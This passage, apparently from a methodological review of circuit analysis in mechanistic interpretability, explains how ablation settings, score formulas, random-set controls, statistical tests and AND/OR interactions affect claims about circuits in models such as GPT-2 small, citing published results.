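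These changes can have opposite effects on different circuits. Keeping the extra connections lowered the IOI circuit's score but raised the accuracy of the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested. Specifying token positions raised the IOI score but sharply lowered the score of a circuit for completing Python documentation, which suggests that the second circuit performs important computation at positions its description omits. Readers therefore cannot correct a published score for its settings by a standard amount.

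Scores also vary between prompts much more than the average shows. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Prompts that introduce the two names in one order scored consistently higher than those with the other order. Because the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well.

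### Information that leaks through the replacement

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how badly a test can go wrong when the replacement still carries information about the input. Dhawan studied flyvis, a network that estimates motion in short film clips. Its wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system and has 604 types of connection. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the full network's response to at least six of eight clips when all other connections were ablated.

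With zeros as the replacement, the search found no such set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten trained networks he tried. When he instead replaced each connection's signal with its own average over the clip being tested, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections.

In 13 of the 16 successful cases, however, the chosen connections formed no path from the light receptors to the output, so they could not have carried the motion signal. The averages carried it instead, because a connection's average signal differs from clip to clip. To prevent this, Dhawan computed the averages from six other films, which showed motion in other directions.

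A leak like this weakens the effect of any ablation. It makes a poor circuit look sufficient when the researcher ablates the complement, and a good circuit look unnecessary when the researcher ablates the circuit itself. The same problem would occur in a language model if the researcher averaged a component's activity over the words of the prompt under test, or over prompts that nearly all have the same answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, avoids averaging over the prompt under test. It computes a separate average for each token position from a large set of problems that it does not use for evaluation.

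The replacement value also affects predictions of what an ablation will do. Dhawan compared EAP's estimates with the measured effect of ablating each connection. Their rank correlation was 0.872 when both used averages from other films, but only 0.126 when the estimates assumed zeros and the measurements used averages. The mismatched estimates still identified the most important connections fairly well, but their sizes were nearly meaningless. A weak measured effect therefore does not contradict an EAP prediction that assumed a different replacement.

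### Turning logit differences into a percentage

Suppose that a researcher tests a circuit on two prompts. The intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5, and the circuit alone has 3 and 1. The researcher can average first and then divide:

(3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 0.5) = 89%.

Or the researcher can divide first and then average:

(3 ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 2 = (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 137.5%.

The first method gives more weight to prompts where the model has a strong preference. The second gives every prompt the same weight, so a prompt with an intact value near zero can dominate the result. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave the IOI circuit a substantially higher score.

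If 3 and 1 were instead the values left after ablating a circuit, the first method would give a loss of 11% and the second a gain of 37.5%. The ablation would have lowered the value on one prompt by 1 and raised it on the other by 0.5, which can't be seen from either percentage. The average absolute change would be 0.75, a third of the average intact value.

Researchers can prevent very large ratios by dropping prompts with small denominators. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) did this in its patching experiments and kept 229 of 256 prompt pairs on one task. The cut-off can change the result, so researchers should fix it in advance and report how many prompts it removed.

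The score also needs a sensible zero point. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) subtract the corrupted value from both the circuit's value and the clean value before dividing, as in the formula for the share restored. In their IOI prompts, a third name replaces the second "John", which leaves the two original names about equally likely. The corrupted value is then close to zero, so the subtraction changes little. It matters more when the corrupted prompt makes the opposite answer more likely. If the clean value is 3, the corrupted value is −3 and the circuit scores 1, plain division gives 33%, but subtracting first gives 67%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar formula, but its zero point is the value when every node in the model is mean-ablated. Scores from the two formulas are comparable only if their zero points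 are close.

A score should also penalise overshooting the original output. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan first counted a set of connections as successful if it kept more than 80% of the network's output on one stimulus. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but their scores ranged from below 0 to above 3 times the original output, and in some cases above 1,000 times. Under the eight-clip test, which also limits direction, size and overall activity, the same sets reproduced at most two clips.

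Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, build this penalty into the formula. They measure how much a model's preference between two words changes when one symbol becomes more common in the prompt. Their removal score is

1 − |change after ablation| ÷ |intact change|.

If the change is 2 in the intact model and −1 after ablation, the share lost, calculated the usual way, is 150%. The removal score is 0.5, because the model still responds half as strongly, but in the opposite direction.

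Li and colleagues also warn that a small intact change magnifies every error. Their intact changes ranged from 0.239 to 3.184, depending on the order of the symbols. An error of 0.1 would lower the score by 0.42 at the smallest change and by 0.03 at the largest. They patch from high counts to low and from low to high, and their search accepts a set if its recovery averages 0.70 across the two directions. A set that scored 1.0 in one direction and 0.4 in the other would pass, so they also report each direction separately.

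### Logit difference, probability, accuracy and KL divergence

A large effect can disappear when the score is already near its limit. If an ablation halves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 8 to 4, and these are the only plausible words, the probability of "Mary" falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%. Accuracy does not change, because "Mary" is still ahead. Researchers call this saturation. By contrast, when the two logits are close, a drop in their difference from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from 73% to 27% and turns a right answer into a wrong one.

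Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for the two negative name movers by restoring each head's clean activity in a corrupted run. The probability of the right name in that run was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection under their rule. With a corruption that changed all three names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable, though the logit difference still revealed both.

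Accuracy can also mislead because many components usually contribute to an answer. Removing any one of them may not change the model's top-ranked word, so they all look unimportant. Or removing one may be just enough to change that word, making that component look solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy is more suitable for confirming a whole circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

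The logit difference avoids most of these problems, but it can produce false positives in denoising. Suppose that it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that breaks the model and makes both names equally likely raises the value from −3 to 0. By the formula, the patch has restored 50% of the behaviour. Researchers can catch this by checking whether the probability of the correct name rose.

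Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' whole output distributions. If P(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the probability after the intervention, then

KL = sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t)).

KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows with any deviation, so a circuit cannot improve its score by leaving out the components that suppress the answer. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy because a circuit can pick the right word without reproducing the model's output. However, KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task, and it does not show whether the behaviour became stronger or weaker. It can also become infinite when very small probabilities are rounded to zero, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports for Pythia-160M.

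Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree. Zhang and Nanda also recommend the logit difference over probability.

### A rule for each choice

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Ablate units of the size that the claim names. |
| Component type | If the claim names edges, ablate edges. |
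| Replacement value | Decide which information the claim is about, and choose a value that removes it. Take averages from prompts outside the evaluation set, and add prompts until the score stops changing. |
| Token positions | If the claim names positions, keep the circuit's activity only there. |
| Direction | Report noising and denoising separately. |
| Set | Ablate the circuit to test necessity and its complement to test sufficiency. |
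| Score | Use the logit difference, averaged before dividing, and show the spread over prompts. Add KL divergence if the claim covers the whole output. |

No single setting is right for every claim, so a researcher should name one as the main test in advance and report several others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup heads in the IOI task, does this for the replacement value, repeating its comparison with zeros, means, activity from other prompts, and random values with a matching mean and spread. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. The study's own method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four, so its advantage does not depend on which replacement is used.

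Comparing results across replacement values and scores can help explain a weak effect. If a circuit has a strong effect under zero ablation but a weak one under mean ablation, it may supply something that every prompt in the averaging set needs, or the zeros may have disrupted later layers. Averaging over more varied text can help separate these explanations, since it removes the shared information without setting the activity to zero. If the logit difference falls sharply but accuracy does not, the model's original preference for the correct answer was usually large enough to survive the drop. If the effect is weak under every reasonable replacement and every score, the cause is more likely to lie in the circuit claim or in the rest of the network.

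## Comparing the effect with chance

A measured effect can vary by chance with both the parts chosen and the prompts used. Ablating a circuit might lower the logit difference by 8% on one batch of prompts but by 2% or 15% on another. Running more prompts gives a better estimate of the circuit's effect, but testing whether other parts would have the same effect requires ablating control sets.

### Random sets and matched sets

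The simplest control is a random set with as many parts as the circuit, ablated in the same way on the same prompts. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used this control to test five attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each prompt lists four words and repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, picked the five with the largest effects on 100 prompts, and measured their effects again on 100 other prompts. On average, zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412. Across 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average drop was 0.029, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113.

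Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation can disturb all later layers. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original five. Their average effect was 0.051, so location explains little of the effect. Huang calculated all these figures from the effects of ablating heads one at a time. This requires no extra runs, but it cannot detect damage that appears only when several heads are missing at once. Testing a claim about a whole circuit requires ablating its components together, and doing the same for each control.

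Choosing comparison heads from the same layer may not be enough. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of the language model Gemma 4 31B, reports that ablating one head did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similarly large activity, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output weights. Much of this head's apparent importance may therefore come from how strongly it writes to the residual stream.

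A large effect can also mean that the ablation damaged the model in general. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested for this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They blocked 100 heads from attending to the image, measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, and subtracted the fall when the image was unrelated to the question. Two sets of heads scored 0.116 and 0.126, while random sets matched for layer averaged about zero. The effect remained when the controls also matched the heads' total attention to the image. Whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads scored no more than 0.025.

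Another check for general damage is to ablate the same parts on a different task. Ablating Huang's five heads had an effect 0.139 larger on copying than on simple addition, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to show a gap at least that large. In a planned repeat with 500 prompts, the gap shrank to 0.056 and the percentage rose to 27.4%. The heads matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to it. A task that GPT-2 small can do would have been a more informative comparison than addition, because the model got none of the sums right.

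A control can also test the discovery method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the method to versions of the network with randomised weights. If the method finds circuits that score just as well in those versions, a good score in the trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random set of the same size | Removing any set this large has the same effect |
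| Set matched for layer | Parts at this depth are generally important |
| Set matched for activity or output weights | The parts simply write large outputs |
| Set chosen to cause general damage | The score falls whenever the model breaks |
| Same circuit on another task | The circuit supports many behaviours |
| Same discovery method on a randomised network | The method finds circuits in any network |

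None of these controls helps if the code ablates the wrong thing. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of all heads in a layer through one matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Huang audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this step, which removes a mixture of every head's output. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two sets of top five heads did not overlap. A weak effect may therefore result from a programming error. Researchers can check for this by confirming that the ablation changes only the intended head's output before the mixing step.

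### How many control sets to draw

If k of B control sets do at least as much damage as the circuit, the usual estimate of how often chance would produce such a result is

p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1).

Adding one to each count prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws could justify. None of Huang's 1,000 random sets matched the five heads on copying, so p = 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001.

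The number of control sets drawn limits how small p can be. With 20 control sets, p cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, so they used Holm's correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 control sets, the corrected value could not have been lower than 0.57, however strong the effect. They drew 250 control sets for each of the two best sets of heads, and the corrected value was 0.048.

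A single control set is even less reliable. In another experiment, Kadir and Sonntag redirected the heads' attention to one part of the image and measured how far the answer followed. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 discovered sets did significantly better than its controls. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem in the language model Pythia 1B. The task score was 4.05% without any ablation and 36.05% after ablating one random set, but eight more random sets averaged only 8.02%. A researcher who used only the first set as a control could wrongly conclude that the circuit's effect was weak.

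### Formal tests on six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the main claims about circuits into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be unlikely were it true. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, between 40% and 60%.
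- **Independence** tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the model's scores are statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality** tests for superfluous edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. For each original edge, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than removing an added edge does, in over 90% of comparisons.

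Rejecting any of these null hypotheses counts against the circuit, but in two more flexible tests, rejection counts in its favour. The **sufficiency** test's null hypothesis is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit. The **partial necessity** test's null hypothesis is that ablating the circuit has at most a 90% chance of doing more harm than ablating a random one. Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass either test at the 5% level.

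They applied the tests to two compiled models, where the correct circuit is known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, for example by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

| Test | Compiled (two) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
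| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the complement | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The main text classifies the Python documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the IOI circuit, without making either less faithful.

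The sufficiency results depend on the size of the random circuits, since a larger one is more likely to contain the whole proposed circuit. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed the sufficiency test against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

The equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each prompt, so a circuit that falls slightly short on every prompt fails as badly as one that does not work at all. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts and failed, although it keeps 87% of the average logit difference. In the equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is right, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

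They also found that ablating more of a model does not always do more damage. For IOI and greater-than, patching the entire model with activity from another prompt did less damage than patching the circuit alone. Zero ablation did not produce this pattern. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough by itself to judge the circuit's quality.

### Six heads in a particle-physics classifier

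Particle colliders produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists use neural networks to tell which jets came from a top quark. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a circuit in a small transformer trained for this task. When they zeroed all but six of its 16 attention heads, the model reached an AUC of 0.953, or 97.3% of the full model's 0.979.

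That result is weaker evidence for the circuit than it looks, because random sets of six heads also score well. The average AUC of 200 such sets was 0.869, which is 89% of the full model's. Eight of the 200 did at least as well as the circuit, which puts the circuit at the 96th percentile and gives p = 9 ÷ 201, or 0.045. If the same proportion holds for all 8,008 possible sets of six heads, about 320 of them do at least as well.

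Some of this overlap is unavoidable in such a small model. A random set shares 2.25 heads with the circuit on average, and 37.5% of random sets include the circuit's most important head, which alone reached 88.6% of the full AUC. Rai and Ganguly think the model also stores the information somewhat redundantly, so that many small sets of heads can do the task. Part of their justification for choosing this circuit is that its heads are easy to interpret as a source, relays and a readout. The random baseline supports the claim that these six heads work unusually well together, but it doesn't show that they are the only ones that could.

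Rai and Ganguly report the percentile rather than the z-score (the distance from the control average in standard deviations). The random sets had a standard deviation of 0.125, so the circuit's z-score would be 0.67. That would make the circuit look ordinary, because a few very poor random sets stretch the distribution downwards.

### Closure validation

A z-score can also make an effect look much stronger than it is. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads whose attention became focused on the same inputs, then tested whether each group was a circuit. The test, called closure, compares the damage from zeroing the group with the damage from zeroing each of five random sets of heads of the same size. For a group to pass, zeroing it must raise the loss (the model's prediction error) and lower both the accuracy and the logit of the right token. At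 least one of these changes must also stand out from those caused by zeroing the random sets, and no more than one random set may raise the loss as much.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Controls, mean ± SD | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 |
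| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 |

The groups in the first four rows passed, though Xu calls the second a weak pass. In OLMo 1B, the loss rose less on natural text than on synthetic text, but the z-score for natural text was 20 times as high because the five controls on that text happened to give similar results. Five controls are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the lowest possible p-value with five controls is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17.

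The result for Pythia 1B on natural text would look like no effect without the controls. The loss rose by only 0.05, but the five random ablations lowered it by an average of 0.24. Accuracy also fell, from 27.9% to 21.1%. The logit of the right token fell by 3 while the loss barely changed, which Xu takes as a sign that later parts of the model compensate for the missing heads. A simpler possibility is that other logits fell too, since the probabilities and the loss stay the same if every logit falls by 3. Because the average loss rose so little, lower logits for other tokens must have offset most of the drop in the right token's logit. A shift common to all logits doesn't affect a logit difference.

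OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. Xu found the 22 heads by analysing inputs with similar routing. The grouping was statistically significant, about three standard deviations above random groupings of the inputs. But zeroing the heads lowered the loss on those inputs, and lowered it even more on others. This group would have passed a test for any difference from the controls, so the prediction has to include the direction of the effect. The result comes from a single mixture-of-experts model and only from zero ablation, so it does not show that such models lack circuits of this kind.

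### Variation between prompts

The choice of prompts affects both the measured effect and the circuit itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean effect. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

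Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. With a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean, easily small enough to show that the effect is not zero. Ranking edges takes far more prompts. If two edges differ in effect by 5% and vary independently, a researcher needs about 770 prompts for the expected gap to exceed the margin of error. Edges near a discovery method's cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit by chance.

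Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences by bootstrapping, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and running the discovery method on each. They calculated the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. The overlap was 0.799 when they rephrased the prompts and 0.790 when they generated new datasets. The bootstrap figure may be lower partly because each resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits others.

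*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap overlap is above 0.8. It also distinguishes changes in the circuit from variation in its score between prompts. When a circuit is unstable, a weak effect from one edge is little evidence against the rest of the circuit, because the circuit found with a different sample might not include that edge.

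### Bounds that allow early stopping

Researchers often check the results while an experiment is running and stop once the results seem clear. This invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, because each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and the chance that at least one misses increases with repeated checks.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method that remains valid however often the researcher looks. It puts bounds on the average of a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of behaviour restored by patching, over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with a half-width of at most ε when

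n ≥ log(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of error and the logarithm is natural. To allow for early stopping, Asiaee divides δ among all possible stopping points. The interval after run n gets an error chance of 6δ ÷ (π²n²), and these chances add up to δ over an infinite number of runs. The probability that any of the intervals ever misses is then at most δ, so the researcher can stop at any point.

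The price is a wider interval. For 95% confidence, the two formulas require roughly these numbers of runs:

| Half-width | Number of runs fixed in advance | Checking after every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 890 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 4,170 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 139,000 |

These figures assume the worst case, in which scores vary as much as possible. Asiaee's preferred version needs fewer runs when scores vary little. It keeps an imaginary account for every candidate value of the average and bets against that value on each run. If the candidate value is correct, the bets are fair, and the account has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The method rules out any candidate value whose account grows that much.

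Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small by restoring clean activity in corrupted runs. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2% of the behaviour on average. The betting version needed 102 runs to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the worst-case version needed 1,875. The three name movers alone restored 96.4%, but removing them from the intact model reduces the behaviour by only 5%, so a precise bound on sufficiency does not show whether a circuit is necessary.

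The method's guarantee covers only the chosen score, which may not be the right one. Asiaee's patching score also sets negative values to zero, which can inflate weak effects. If a patch restores 10% on half of the prompts and −10% on the other half, the average is zero, but setting the negative values to zero raises it to 5%. Allowing scores from −1 to 1 avoids this, but the worst-case formula then requires four times as many runs.

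### No effect or too few prompts

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. A model has an intact logit difference of 3.5, and before the test the researcher decides that a loss of at least 10%, or 0.35, would matter. Ablating the circuit on 25 prompts lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across prompts. The standard error is 1.0 ÷ √25 = 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval is

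0.10 ± 2.06 × 0.20, or −0.31 to 0.51.

As a share of the intact value, this range runs from a gain of 9% to a loss of 15%. It includes both zero and losses large enough to matter, so there are too few prompts to tell whether the intervention has a meaningful effect.

Now suppose that 2,500 prompts give the same mean and standard deviation. The standard error falls to 0.02, and the interval becomes 0.06 to 0.14, or a loss of 2% to 4%. The ablation has an effect, but it is smaller than the researcher decided would matter. If the interval had instead been −0.03 to 0.05, the data would be consistent with no effect and would still exclude a loss of 10%.

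The researcher can estimate the required number of prompts before the test:

n ≈ 7.84 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest loss that matters)².

The formula gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero when the true loss is a given size. Here, that number is 64 for a loss of 0.35 and 784 for a loss of 0.10. The formula assumes independent prompts, and hundreds of prompts from one template may provide much less information than the same number of independent prompts.

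To compare the circuit with a control set, the researcher can ablate each separately on the same prompts and calculate the confidence interval from the difference between the two effects on each prompt. If the circuit lowers the logit difference by 0.10 on average and a matched control lowers it by 0.09, the circuit's extra effect is only 0.01. The clear loss of 2% to 4% would then be very little evidence for the circuit, even with 2,500 prompts.

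## Checking for parts that stand in for each other or work only together

A part can matter to a behaviour and still have a weak effect on every batch of prompts, because the effect of ablating it depends on what the other parts do. Suppose two parts, A and B, feed one output. Both are on (1) for the clean input and off (0) for the corrupted input. The output may need at least one part (OR), need both (AND) or average the two. Noising A turns it off while B stays on, and denoising A turns it on while B stays off.

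| Structure | Change from noising A | Change from denoising A | Change from noising both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the OR case, noising A leaves the output at 1 because B is still on, so A looks unnecessary, but denoising shows that A can produce the output alone. In the AND case, noising A breaks the output, but denoising A has no effect while B is off. The attention head in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" circuit works this way, so denoising it alone had no effect. Noising and denoising agree only when the output is the average of A and B, which is also the only case where the separate noising effects of A and B add up to their joint effect.

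An irrelevant part would score 0 under both noising and denoising, so denoising can distinguish it from a part in an OR structure, but noising cannot.

### Which connections each direction finds

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In each gate, several parts send input to one receiving part, and in an ADDER gate their contributions simply sum. The paper illustrates this with a tiny transformer in which two attention heads each write 1 to the residual stream, and a nonlinear function turns the sum x into the output. The function ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, makes an AND gate, because the output is 1 only if both heads are active. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) makes an OR gate, because one active head is enough. The heads are the same in both versions, so the difference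 between AND and OR comes from the function applied after them.

According to Chen and colleagues, noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not all those of OR gates, while denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but not all those of AND gates. The algorithm determines how many of the remaining edges a method finds. When ACDC uses noising on an OR gate, removing the first edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC drops that edge permanently. Removing the second edge then makes the output collapse, so ACDC keeps it. The search order therefore determines which edge is kept. EAP scores each edge with all the others intact, so it gives both edges scores near zero and may miss the whole gate.

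Like one of two parallel circuits, a circuit with only one edge from each OR gate can be faithful even if ablating it changes little. Ablating a circuit destroys the behaviour only if the circuit includes every edge of each OR gate. It needs to include only one edge of each AND gate, because ablating any one edge breaks the gate.

Chen and colleagues run the discovery method with both noising and denoising to find both kinds of gate. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They can also build one combined circuit by adding the two scores for each edge. In ACDC, for example, they add the changes in KL divergence from the clean run and the corrupted run and compare the total with the threshold. Running both directions takes about twice the computation of running one.

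They checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same part. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

Ablating the combined circuits also did more damage than ablating noising circuits of the same size on all three tasks, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found by learning a mask, two noising circuits differed by about 90 more edges on average than two combined circuits did. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, so a test of sufficiency alone would not reveal their advantage.

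The labels depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that are missing from the denoising circuit, and these are mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore use circuits with about the same number of edges. The mix of gates also depends on the discovery method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and the mask-learning method found far fewer OR edges, so these counts are poor evidence of how much redundancy a model has.

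Their analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. Suppose instead that the output is 1 if A and B are both on, or if C and D are both on. Noising A changes nothing because C and D still work, and denoising A changes nothing because B is off. The same is true of B, C and D, so all four parts score zero in both directions even though the output depends entirely on them. Noising A and C together would change the output to 0, and denoising A and B together would restore it to 1.

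### Measuring an interaction effect

Real components are rarely simply on or off. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, provide a measure that works for any score. It comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause according to the paths that carry it. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the component. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the scores of the two ordinary runs. Y(a′, M(a)) is the score of a corrupted run with M's clean activity patched in, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the score of a clean run with M's corrupted activity. Then

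denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

In mediation analysis, the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the noising effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE). The difference between them is the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

so that noising effect = PIE + INT. The interaction is the amount by which M's effect changes when the rest of the model goes from its corrupted state to its clean state. For A in the OR structure, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the denoising effect of 1. For AND, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which accounts for the whole noising effect. For the average, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

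Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with different names. The table shows the effects of six heads from the IOI circuit, in units of logit difference.

| Head | Group | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
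| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Denoising head 9.9 restores more of the preference for the right name than denoising any other head, but most of this effect disappears in the clean run (2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294), and the head ranks twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 drops from second by denoising to 142nd by noising, and noising it raises the logit difference. A researcher who tested these heads only by noising could easily conclude that they matter little.

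Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the opposite pattern, which resembles AND. They help keep the name movers from copying the repeated name, but the corrupted prompt normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy. Restoring the clean activity of either head in the corrupted run therefore has almost no effect.

Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but leave out name mover 9.6 and some of the backup heads. The top 26 by denoising include all three name movers but only one of those nine heads. Means also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the size of its mean.

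The sign of an interaction alone does not identify the structure. Head 10.7 has a positive interaction, like heads 8.6 and 5.5, but it pushes towards the wrong name and pushes less strongly in the clean run. The interaction also fails to detect the structure with two pairs of parts, because it is zero for all four parts.

### When the interaction vanishes

In a transformer, some information always bypasses the component under test, through the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the bypass changes, and how curved the later computation is between those states. If the output were A × B, for example, the interaction would be the change in A times the change in B, and halving both changes would reduce it to a quarter. The interaction is zero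 if either change is zero, or if the component and the bypass affect the score additively.

The choice of corrupted prompt can make interactions larger or smaller. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between heads' noising and denoising effects was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in only one word. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI with different names was only 0.15.

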